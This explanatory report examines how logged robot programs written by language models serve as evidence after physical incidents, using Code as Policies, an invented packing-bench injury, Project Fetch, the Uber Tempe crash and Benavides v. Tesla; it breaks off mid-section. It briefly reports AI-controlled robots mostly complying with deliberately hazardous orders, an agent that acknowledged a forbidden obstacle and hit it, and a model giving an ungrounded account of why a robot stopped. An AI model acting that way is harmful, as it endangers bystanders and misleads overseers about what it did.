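# Logged robot programs as evidence after physical incidents

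## How a language model programs a robot, and what an investigator needs to know

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write the software that moves a robot. A person says what they want in ordinary words, the model writes a short program, usually in Python, and the robot runs it. Researchers call this approach "code as policy", after a 2023 system called Code as Policies. Because the program is plain text, the robot's owner can save it, and after an accident anyone who reads Python can see which movements it called for. The program may not be enough to reconstruct the accident, assign responsibility for it and reproduce the failure, because it is only one of the steps between the person's request and the movement of the robot's motors.

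General-purpose models got much better at controlling robots during 2026. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had models write and run code to steer a simulated humanoid through ten household and light industrial tasks (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored episodes, including every one with the toy piano. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine. On physical two-armed robots, the robotics company XDOF measured GPT-6.2 Astra at 41.2% over 16 tasks, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, ranks language models first and second, ahead of every architecture designed specifically for robots.

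Not all robots controlled by a language model leave a program behind. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of connecting a model to a robot. The model can choose each motor command itself, which leaves a long list of numbers as the record. It can give high-level orders to a separate neural network that has already learned to walk or grasp, but then the reasons for a particular movement lie inside that network, where nobody can read them. Or it can write a controller in Python, which leaves conditions and steps that a person can follow.

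Speed is one reason to have a model write code rather than control the robot directly. Berman and colleagues estimate that real-time control of a legged robot takes roughly 83 commands a second, and the models they tested could produce well under one. A program, once written, runs without waiting for the model. Direct control is nonetheless becoming more common. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra specifying gripper positions itself, with pauses of several seconds between moves.

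### From a request to a movement

Suppose someone in a kitchen tells a robot arm, "Put the blue mug on the tray." Speech software turns the sound into text. Both the recording and the transcript are worth saving, because an investigator can identify a transcription error only by comparing the two.

The robot's software then puts those seven words into a prompt, the full input that the model receives. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for testing models that write robot code, and its prompts are probably typical. They contain observations of the scene, a list of the functions that the program may use with a short description of each, and sometimes worked examples. Engineers wrote nearly all of that. An investigator would want the whole prompt, including any images, and the model's exact version and settings.

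Back comes the program. An invented one for the mug might read:

```python
mug = find("blue mug")
tray = find("tray")
grasp(mug)
move_to(tray.x, tray.y, tray.z + 0.10)
release()
```

The first two lines are perception calls. Each gets the location of something from a vision system and uses the value returned. The other three call primitives, which are ready-made functions written by the robot's engineers. Fu and colleagues had models do the same tasks with high-level primitives and then with only the low-level functions that make them up. In their example, a model wrote a long stretch of code to replace a single high-level call. In the mug program, all of that code would be inside `grasp`, hidden from anyone reading the program. Whoever saves the program therefore also needs to save the version of the primitives, because a software update can change what `grasp` does.

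The program also doesn't contain the tray's position. The name `tray.z` stands for a height that the vision system supplies when the code runs, and that height is lost when the program ends unless some part of the system records it. In CaP-X, the models sometimes print such values because the printed output and any error messages go back to the model after each run. These printed values give an investigator some evidence, but only by chance. A deliberate log would keep every returned value with its time and the camera image it came from.

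`move_to` passes its three coordinates to the controller, the lower-level software that turns commands into motor movements and may limit or reject them. In CaP-X, this layer includes a motion planner and a solver that calculates which joint angles will bring the gripper to a given point, and it can check for collisions and points out of reach. The program specifies only the destination, so if the arm's elbow hits a bystander on the way to the tray, the saved program will not show the path it took. The planned path, any rejected commands and the safety limits in force at the time are therefore worth recording. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) manual for inspectors, describes checksums, short codes computed from the safety settings, as a quick way to see whether those settings have changed since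 the last inspection.

Then the motors turn, and sensors in the joints measure where the arm actually goes. A data recorder for robots would store these readings, along with camera footage and force measurements.

An investigator may need more than one program, for two reasons. In a replanning loop, the model receives the result of one program and writes the next during the task, so the order and timing of the programs matter. A program may also use older code. The models in the Artificial Analysis test practised each task five times and carried their saved notes and code into the scored runs. An investigator who saved only the last program from such a robot could find that it calls a function the model wrote earlier and stored elsewhere.

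### The investigator's three questions

After an accident, an investigator wants to know what the software commanded the robot to do, who is responsible, and whether anyone can reproduce the failure.

If a mug breaks while a robot arm is handling it, the saved program may not show why. The vision system might have placed the tray 13 centimetres too low, so that the arm drove the mug into the tray's edge exactly as commanded. Or the vision system and the controller might both have worked, and the mug slid out of the gripper. The saved program would be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs the value that the perception call returned and an independent measurement of what the arm and the mug did. Even laboratories need independent records of what happened. 量子位 reports that people marked the failed grasps and collisions by hand in XDOF's trials.

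An investigator can measure what the software commanded and what the robot did. It is harder to determine the physical cause of the incident, such as a bad height estimate or a weak grip, and why the model wrote a program that never checked whether the gripper was holding anything. The prompt may help with the second question. If its list of functions included no way to read the grip, that would explain the missing check. A comment in the code such as "the mug is now secure" helps much less, because the model generated it in the same way as the rest of the program and may have had no reading to base it on.

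To assign responsibility, an investigator needs records about people and companies, and a Python file contains few of those. The records should show who gave the instruction, who wrote the standing text of the prompt, who built the primitives, who set the controller's limits and perhaps who stood near the stop button, with dates for each. The investigator also needs the contract or manual that says who was to check what. The robot's owner may not hold all of this evidence. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, expects general models to work robots from the cloud, with updates that can take place entirely there. If a model is hosted in this way, on its provider's servers, the company that holds the record of its version may never have seen the robot.

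### Replay and regeneration

"Reproducing the failure" can mean two procedures that answer different questions.

Replay means running the logged program again on the recorded inputs. Say the log shows that `find("tray")` returned a height of 0.42 metres. An engineer replaces the vision system with a stand-in that always returns 0.42 and runs the program, which again commands the arm to carry the mug to 0.52 metres. The real tray stood at 0.55, so the mug was bound to hit it. The engineer then changes the stand-in's value to 0.55. Now the program commands 0.65, which clears the tray, so the fault lies in the height estimate and not in the program's logic. Fu and colleagues use a similar method to separate reasoning errors from vision errors, running some trials with exact positions from the simulator and others with estimates from a vision system. Replay requires the logged return values but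 no language model. By itself it reproduces only the commands, so finding out whether a wet mug would slip requires a real gripper or a good simulation.

Regeneration means giving the model the recorded prompt again and seeing what program it writes. Language models are often nondeterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs, so one attempt proves little. Suppose the investigator sends the mug prompt twenty times, and six of the new programs, like the one that ran on the day of the accident, don't check the grip before the arm moves. This suggests that the model omits the check fairly often with this prompt, which matters to whoever decides whether the robot returns to service. The results don't show what happened to the mug, and even twenty programs with the check would not rule out a fault in the one that ran. If the provider has since replaced the model, the test measures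 a different model's behavior.

### What accident inquiries record now

None of this resembles the public record of robot accidents so far. OSHA publishes short summaries of the accidents it investigates, and *Employee killed when burned by robotic hot metal pourer* is one of the fuller ones. In February 1996 two employees of a gas supplier were visiting a foundry to prepare an estimate, escorted by the foundry's head of maintenance. A robot pouring molten aluminium stopped unexpectedly. The escort went to look for the problem, found it about five minutes later in another area some 20 feet away, and adjusted a switch. The robot then started pouring again. The visitors were standing within its reach, and a ladle of roughly 150 pounds, full of metal at 1,400 degrees Fahrenheit, pinned one of them against a mould and killed him.

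This account describes the events clearly but doesn't cover the software. It doesn't explain what the switch signalled to the controller, why the robot resumed without a separate start command, or whether the system could detect people in the area. OSHA's summary of a 1994 death, *Employee crushed to death by activated robot*, has even less detail. It reports that a worker adjusting a machine was holding the robot's controls and "apparently activated the robot" as he bent over to check the settings. A log of commands would settle whether he did.

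The inspection files may hold more than these summaries. Investigators also examine some deaths more closely, though not always immediately. On January 19, 2001, a gantry robot struck a 29-year-old man on the head and killed him. MIFACE, a Michigan programme that investigates deaths at work, heard of it the same day, and one of its researchers visited the facility with the state's compliance officer on February 5. Seventeen days could be long enough for a robot's software to overwrite a log that nobody had saved.

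OSHA has a fair reason to leave software out of its summaries. Its manual names software errors as a possible source of danger, but does not suggest a program error as the cause of any of the four typical accidents it describes. The causes it suggests are missing guards, power that nobody had locked off, a badly placed switch, or a worker who did not know what the program would do next. A conventional robot's program is also usually still available after an accident. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's summary of a 2018 death in which a man adjusted a sensor, watched three robots complete two cycles without incident, and stepped into one robot's area during the third. An investigator could have watched the robots run another cycle. But a language model may generate a program for a single request, and if nobody saved that program, an investigator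 cannot run it again.

### Has a generated program injured anyone?

A search of recent news, which returned coverage from June to November 2026, found no confirmed case of a generated program hurting a person. The search did not cover AI incident databases or court records.

The closest case found was a staged test, described in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026). The research group Robocurve put three AI models in control of real two-armed robots and repeatedly asked them to carry out five deliberately hazardous tasks. In 300 trials, the researchers counted 22 explicit refusals, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task. An injury is therefore easy to imagine, at least when someone gives a dangerous order, but the test doesn't measure how often generated programs go wrong during harmless tasks.

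The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that robot code written by a language model has never injured anyone. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones, and described the amputations and fractures in each group. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 accidents under the keyword "Robot" between January 2019 and February 2024, and none of their titles mentions software. If a language model had written the code behind another such accident, its entry would probably look the same as the others.

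## What one saved program settles after a collision

The practice of having a language model write a robot's program goes back to *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), by a team at Google. The team used Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained to write ordinary software, to write programs for a table-top robot arm and a wheeled robot in an office kitchen, with no extra training on robot data. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) credits that work with setting the pattern for the coding agents that now operate robots. The design matters after an accident because it determines what is in the file an investigator opens and what is elsewhere.

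### How Code as Policies produces a program

The prompt has two parts. The first, which Liang and colleagues call Hints, consists mainly of import statements such as `from utils import get_pos, put_first_on_second`. These name the primitives and perception calls the model may use. The second, Examples, pairs instructions, written as Python comments, with code that carries them out. The new instruction goes at the end as another comment, and the model writes the code that follows it.

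An import statement doesn't explain how a function works. The model has to infer that from the function's name and from the Examples, so Liang and colleagues advise engineers to choose descriptive names. In one of their demonstrations, the prompt never specified what a function called `get_obj_bbox_xyxy` returned, but the model correctly guessed from the name that it returned the corners of a box around an object. If the guess had been wrong, the program would have shown no more sign of doubt. Liang and colleagues also found that bugs in the prompt lead to incorrect programs. They advise engineers with a faulty program to look first at the Examples closest to the instruction, and an investigator could well start there too.

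During a session, the system can add each instruction and the resulting code to the prompt. This lets a person say "undo the last action", but the program for that request makes little sense without the earlier programs.

The model sometimes calls a function that doesn't exist. To catch this, the system converts each new program into a syntax tree, a structured form in which function calls are easy to find, and looks for names with no definition. It prompts the model to write each missing function, then checks the new function the same way, until nothing is missing. In one demonstration, a person asked the robot to move all blocks above a certain size. The model wrote a function to pick out the large objects. That function called another one to get an object's area, which the model also had to write. A log of the first program alone would not contain the code for either function.

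Other lines send a new request to the model while the robot is working. For instance, `parse_obj('the left most block')` calls the model, which writes a second short program to work out which block is meant. In the saved program, the line looks like any other function call.

Before running a program, the system checks that it contains no import statements, no special variables beginning with two underscores, and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, two Python functions that run text as code. These rules protect the computer, but a program that drove the robot's arm into someone's hand would still pass.

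Python then runs the program and stores its variables in a dictionary that starts out empty. An engineer who saved this dictionary after each run would get many of the values returned by perception calls with almost no extra work. But the dictionary keeps only the last value of each variable, it misses values that the program uses without assigning them to a variable, and it is lost if somebody cuts the power before the system saves it.

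### A constructed collision

The following incident is invented, along with its program and all its figures.

A worker at a packing bench says to a robot arm, "Bring me the white cup, quickly." The arm picks up the cup, carries it towards a rubber mat in front of her, and strikes her left hand, breaking a finger. On the robot's computer her employer finds this file, saved a few seconds before the accident:

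```python
 1  # bring me the white cup, quickly.
 2  cup = get_obj_pos("white cup")
 3  mat = get_obj_pos("handover mat")
 4  set_speed(0.8)
 5  open_gripper()
 6  move_to(cup.x, cup.y, cup.z + 0.20)
 7  move_to(cup.x, cup.y, cup.z)
 8  close_gripper()
 9  move_to(cup.x, cup.y, cup.z + 0.20)
10  move_to(mat.x, mat.y, mat.z + 0.20)
11  move_to(mat.x, mat.y, mat.z + 0.02)
12  open_gripper()
```

Line 1 is the instruction. The perception calls in lines 2 and 3 run before anything moves. Line 4 sets a speed of 0.8, a number the worker never mentioned. The model supplied it to fit the word "quickly". In one of Liang and colleagues' demonstrations, Codex similarly raised the speed in the code from 0.1 to 0.2 when a person asked for a movement again "but faster".

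Lines 5 to 8 open the gripper, move it to 20 centimetres above the cup, lower it and close it. Line 9 lifts the cup straight up 20 centimetres, and line 10 moves it above the mat. Line 11 lowers it to 2 centimetres above the mat's recorded height, and line 12 releases it.

### What the text proves

If the robot ran this file as written, the order of the commands and the offsets of 20 and 2 centimetres are certain. The program specified one speed for the whole job, with no slower setting for the descent in front of a person. Its targets were the cup and the mat, and no line directed the arm at the worker's hand.

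A hand lying flat on the bench is only a few centimetres high. If the positions were right and the arm followed the program, it carried the cup well above the hand during line 10, so the blow must have come from above, during line 11. If a doctor found that the hand was hit from the side, the investigator would have good reason to doubt that the arm moved as the file describes.

The text also shows which checks the model left out. No line checks for a person or tests whether the gripper is holding the cup. The program doesn't check the mat again after line 3 and has no command to stop if the arm touches something.

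The twelve lines establish only that the model didn't write those checks into the program. The robot may still have had them, inside the functions the program calls. Liang and colleagues' primitive `put_first_on_second`, for example, moves the gripper straight down "until contact is detected", so a program that calls it includes a contact check that doesn't appear in the program's own text. `move_to` might contain one as well.

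An investigator can't assume that a coding agent acted on a warning in its prompt. Xu and colleagues gave coding agents simulated household tasks with an obstacle that the prompt told them not to touch, and counted a collision whenever the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre. An agent built on GPT-6 Astra, with a memory of earlier skills and a trained grasping policy to call on, avoided a collision in only 34.4% of episodes. In one failed run, the agent mentioned the wine bottle in its reasoning and then took the shortest path to its target, straight through the bottle. When the researchers added software outside the language model that checked each route before the arm moved and chose safer grasping angles, avoidance rose to 91.9%. The obstacles were bottles, mugs and similar objects, so these figures don't measure the risk to hands. But they make it plausible that an investigator could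 find a clear warning in the prompt and an acknowledgement of it in the model's reasoning, but no commands that act on it.

### What the text leaves open

*Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and other inputs, contrasts discrete code with continuous robot movement, which depends on the machine's body, its calibration and what it touches. At least five explanations of the broken finger fit the same twelve lines of code.

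The perception value may have been wrong because the vision system mistook the worker's dark sleeve for the mat. Line 11 would then have lowered the cup onto her hand, exactly where the program commanded. Liang and colleagues attribute many of their real-world failures to inaccurate detections. One of their detectors recognized toy blocks more reliably when the researchers called them "square" instead of "block".

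Berman and colleagues saw similar failures on a real robot dog, which the models steered directly with high-level movement commands. Grok 4.1 Fast sent the robot charging at the reflection of its target table in a glass door until somebody stopped it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly classed a small trash can directly in front of the robot as out of the way. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg and dragged the can for a couple of metres. A list of movement commands from either run would show a robot walking forward, with nothing obviously wrong.

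To test this explanation, the investigator needs the value that line 3 returned, the camera image behind it and the mat's real position. Robots can record such values automatically (see the section on data recorders). If the mat's logged position is 12 centimetres from its measured position, and the hand was at the logged position, the evidence for the explanation is strong. Asking the robot what happened cannot replace these records. In one of Liang and colleagues' demonstrations, a person asks why the robot stopped, and the model writes a line of code that makes the robot say it saw a banana. The text given to the model included the earlier instruction to move until a banana came into view, but no record of what the camera had detected.

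**A faulty primitive.** Suppose an update changed the input to `set_speed` from metres per second to a fraction of the arm's maximum speed, which is 2 metres per second. Line 4 now produces 1.6 metres per second, twice what the model intended, while the Examples in the prompt still follow the old convention. The program's text is the same before and after the update.

The investigator can't tell from the text who wrote `set_speed` either. In a system that fills in undefined functions, the robot's engineers may have written it, or the model may have generated it a second before the run. The investigator needs the source code of every function as the robot loaded it that day. An engineer can then run line 4 and a single `move_to` in an empty area and measure the speed.

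**A controller override.** Xu and colleagues describe safety filters that change each command only as much as needed to keep the robot within a permitted region. Suppose such a filter's map showed a barcode scanner between the cup and the mat. The filter might have pushed the arm down and around the scanner, so that the cup hit the worker's hand from the side during line 10, although the program text has the cup passing well overhead. Or the controller may have failed to intervene. Perhaps it was supposed to hold the arm to 0.25 metres per second near people, and a technician had turned that limit off.

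Berman and colleagues built one of their simulated tests around this kind of mismatch. The test software gradually corrupts the model's movement commands without warning, and the model has to notice that the robot is drifting off course. To find such a mismatch, an investigator would compare each command the controller received with the one it passed on, and then with the joint readings. The settings in force at the time would show whether the speed limit was on.

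Line 3 may have returned the right position for the mat, and the worker may have put her hand there afterwards. The program read the position once, and the robot then spent several seconds fetching the cup. Generated programs can check positions repeatedly. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the robot moves a red block five centimetres at a time until it is no longer to the left of a blue bowl, and the program reads both positions again before every step. A loop like that would have detected a change in the mat's position, but it would not have detected the hand unless the program also called a function that could detect hands.

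Video would show when the hand arrived, if the camera's clock matches the robot's. If the camera's clock is two seconds behind, a hand that reached the mat just after line 3 ran will seem to have been there already. The investigator would wrongly conclude that the hand was in view when the program made its only observation of the bench.

The computer saved the program when the model returned it, so the file doesn't prove that the arm ever ran it. The system might have rejected the program, and the robot might then have run a second, unsaved one after the worker repeated her request. Or a technician might have been moving the arm manually. Even when a program does run, the robot may not execute the saved text itself. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of systems built around generated code, includes one, Code-BT, that compiles generated programs into behavior trees, a different format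 for controlling robots.

The best evidence that the arm was running this program would be an entry made when the run began, with the time and a hash of the program, a code that changes if the file is edited. Without such an entry, the joint readings can still help. If this program was running, they should show the arm moving down to the cup, up, across, and down to the mat. If they show something else, the arm was probably following other commands.

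A full audit trail would record more than this. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines one as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events with approvals, so that an organization can reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorized it. Of all this, the file from the packing bench has only a time. Research on tracing AI agents is still some way from testing such complete records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that evaluates the whole chain from evidence to action.

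More than one of the five explanations may be true. The 18-centimetre descent in line 11 takes about 0.23 seconds at 0.8 metres per second, 0.11 seconds at 1.6, and 0.72 seconds at 0.25, ignoring the time needed to speed up and slow down. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to something she sees. If the worker moved her hand onto the mat after line 3, she had almost no chance of pulling it away at either of the higher speeds, and a fair chance at the lowest. An investigator who blamed only her hand movement would miss the speed limit that should have protected her.

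### The runaway robot dog

A real near miss from August 2025 is a useful test of this way of reading a program. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. Four worked with the company's AI model, Claude, and four without it. The team without Claude was sitting at a table, still trying to connect to its robot, when the other team's robot charged towards them. The event's organizer grabbed the robot and powered it off before it hurt anyone or damaged anything.

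According to Anthropic, Claude had written most of the program controlling the robot. The command was to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, and the table was less than five metres away. Anthropic attributes the command to the team and calls the mistake an "all-too-human error of arithmetic", but the article doesn't include the program or identify who chose the numbers. A person may have typed them into a controller that Claude had written, or Claude may have put them into a script that a person ran without working out the distance.

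A saved program would have settled more here than the one from the packing bench. The speed and the duration are fixed numbers, so an investigator can multiply them to get five metres without any value from a vision system. The command as Anthropic describes it has no destination and no condition for stopping early. It also doesn't include where the robot stood, which way it faced, how far away the table was or who was sitting there. The robot had a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the program used either to decide when to stop. Measuring the distance from the robot's starting point to the table would supply most of the missing information.

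The other explanations are easier to dismiss than they were at the bench, mainly because people were watching. Anthropic reports that the robot did as instructed, which makes a faulty primitive or an override unlikely. Without witnesses, the investigator would need a record of the robot's actual walking speed and some assurance that nobody had moved the table.

Finding the right program might have been harder, because each member of the team worked with a separate copy of Claude, often on a different approach to the same problem. By the end of the day the team had written about nine times as much code as its rivals, including one controller operated from a laptop keyboard and another that took commands in ordinary language. Anyone collecting all of it that evening would have had to work out which program was running when the robot set off. Cutting the power to stop the robot was clearly right,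 but it may also have erased anything the robot held only in memory.

The best evidence about who chose the numbers may be in audio recordings of the teams rather than in the code, since the recordings might include somebody saying "five seconds". Anthropic recorded everyone on both teams for a video of the experiment, and later used the audio transcripts to count questions and words that express emotion.

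The final program might not have shown the cause of another problem that day. The team with Claude had a green ball and trained its vision software to recognize green balls. The software worked well in testing, but the robot at first had trouble when the ball lay on green artificial grass. An investigator reading the program might find only a call to a ball detector, with no sign that the detector had been trained on green or that the floor was also green.

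### A second trial, with a person approving commands

In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working without a team. A researcher connected a laptop to the robot dog, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. The model did everything else in the three trials.

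The model wrote 1,045 lines of code, compared with 10,309 by the team with Claude in 2025 and 1,136 by the team without it. An investigator would have much less code to search than the team with Claude produced, and having one model do the work removes some of the confusion over whose program was running. But the model also made choices that engineers would normally make. Ilie and colleagues report that it defaulted to an outdated algorithm for detecting objects and then worked around the problem. After an accident, an investigator would want to know which detector the model had chosen, as well as what the detector returned.

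The model was also faster, averaging 12 minutes and 7 seconds for five tasks that had taken the team with Claude 264 minutes. If the 1,045 lines come from a single trial, the model wrote about 86 lines a minute, too fast for most people to check properly. Ilie and colleagues don't report how many commands the researcher approved, whether the researcher rejected any, or how long each decision took.

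An approval log would show an investigator who approved a particular command and when, which Anthropic's account of the 2025 near miss does not. If the researcher approved the command `python walk.py`, the speed and duration would be inside that file, so to be useful the log would also have to include the file's contents at that moment and whether the screen displayed them. Even a complete entry would not show that the researcher knew how far away the nearest table was. The section on dividing responsibility discusses how much responsibility an approval carries.

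## Two car crashes that turned on recorded perception

The file from the packing bench did not show what position the robot's vision system had returned for the mat. After two fatal car crashes, in Arizona in 2018 and Florida in 2019, investigators and lawyers obtained records of what the cars' software had perceived and examined them in public. Neither car ran a generated program, but both, like the robot arm, moved according to what their software reported about the objects around them. The crashes therefore show what a perception record adds to the code and how hard it can be to get one.

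### How Uber's test car predicted movement

On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and published the main account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

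Uber's software detected objects with lidar, radar and cameras. It classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and usually assigned it a goal typical of its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) to predict a path. If that path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's plan.

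When an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, though it could predict a crossing from her speed if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

Under a separate rule for emergencies, the software held off braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the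 impact.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The NTSB's timeline, slightly shortened, runs as follows.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle, by radar | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other, by lidar | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
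| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
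| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the delay ends, the alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None given | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The woman was about 350 feet away when the radar detected her. Each time the software reclassified her, it lost her earlier positions, and every time except the last it predicted that she would stay where she was. When her classification stayed the same for a moment, as it did 3.9 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would move along the lane, the way vehicles and bicycles normally do, but she was walking across it.

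In the last few seconds before the emergency, the car slowed slightly for a right turn at the next intersection, under a plan the software had made 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone who had only the car's speeds could mistake this for a reaction to the woman.

### What the log added to the code

Before the crash, a careful reviewer of Uber's source code could have found the rule that discarded an object's tracking history when its class changed, the missing goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and the one-second delay. But the reviewer could not have learned from the code how much the tracking rule would matter on a real road, because the rule does no harm unless an object's class changes. The log showed that the software reclassified a woman with a bicycle repeatedly within four and a half seconds.

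Several other findings depended on the log. It showed that the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so the car had not simply missed her in the dark. It contained no record of a sensor or system failure, or of the software ever classifying her as a pedestrian. It also showed that the software recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second.

To estimate how much the delay mattered, an investigator needs both the car's speed and distance from the log and the braking limits from the code. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. If it had started braking then, within the limits in force, it would have hit her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39, because the braking force could build up only slowly. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped rather little, unless the woman had cleared the car's path in the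 slightly longer time available. Uber later raised the limit on the build-up of braking force to 20 metres per second cubed, and with that limit the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

The sequence of classes is better established than the reason for it, because the log does not show why the software chose each class. The NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk and a design that didn't allow for jaywalking. But its report also describes how the software handled people away from crosswalks whom it had classified as pedestrians, and says that identifying objects is a challenge for any such system.

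A generated program could contain the same kind of fault. Suppose a program tracks a worker's hand and starts a new track whenever the vision system returns a different label. In testing, the label is always "hand". On the day of the accident, the worker wears gloves and the label switches between "hand" and "cloth" ten times in two seconds, so no track gets long enough for the program to calculate which way the hand is moving. Every line of the program would look reasonable, so an investigator would need the returned labels and their times to see why it failed.

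Camera footage cannot replace those labels. NTSB investigators judged that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the video from the Volvo's forward-facing cameras. In the video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that even an attentive operator had little chance of avoiding the crash. When police recreated the scene four days later at the same hour, the officer driving could see a colleague with a bicycle at the edge of the roadway from 637 feet away. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

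The operator was not paying attention. She told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes, and a streaming company's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The perception record described the software in detail, but the main finding came from other evidence.

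### Who supplied the Tempe evidence

Uber provided the driving data and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of the sensor readings. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the group studying the software had three members: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a technical adviser from Volvo. Engineers who know a system can explain its records much faster than outsiders, but two of the three members worked for companies that the findings could hurt.

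The NTSB could partly check Uber's data against Volvo's control modules, which had recorded the car's motion separately. The two sets of motion data agreed. Volvo's modules did not record what Uber's software had detected or how it had classified the woman, so that part of the timeline depends on Uber alone. There is no sign that Uber altered it, and the record exposed serious faults in Uber's own design, which is some reason to believe it.

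Uber also replayed the crash's recorded sensor data through a newer version of its software, from September 2018. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than four seconds before it. The new version kept tracking history when an object's class changed, but it also included many other changes, so the test can't show which changes made the difference.

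Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo's own simulation suggested that this braking would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organization, also tested the same model of car on a closed course with a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. The NTSB describes no comparable outside test of Uber's claim.

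The NTSB doesn't assign legal liability, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in a civil suit for damages. People who sue after a crash need their own evidence, and the company they are suing may hold much of it.

### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot controls speed and steering but requires the driver to supervise. McGee dropped his phone and looked away from the road to find it. The car went through a T-intersection and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. She died, and he suffered severe injuries. Her family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla.

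The most important evidence was a file that Tesla calls a collision snapshot, which recorded what the car's cameras had detected before the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation, that the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash and received a confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do.

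About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre for a meeting that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. They were the media unit behind the central screen and the Autopilot unit, which still contained the snapshot. A technician copied data from the media unit onto a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. Switching on such a unit can start a software update that overwrites deleted files.

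For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the snapshot. According to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), Tesla described a filing system in which staff could look up a snapshot by the Autopilot unit's identification number or by a trip number. The plaintiffs could not run either search themselves.

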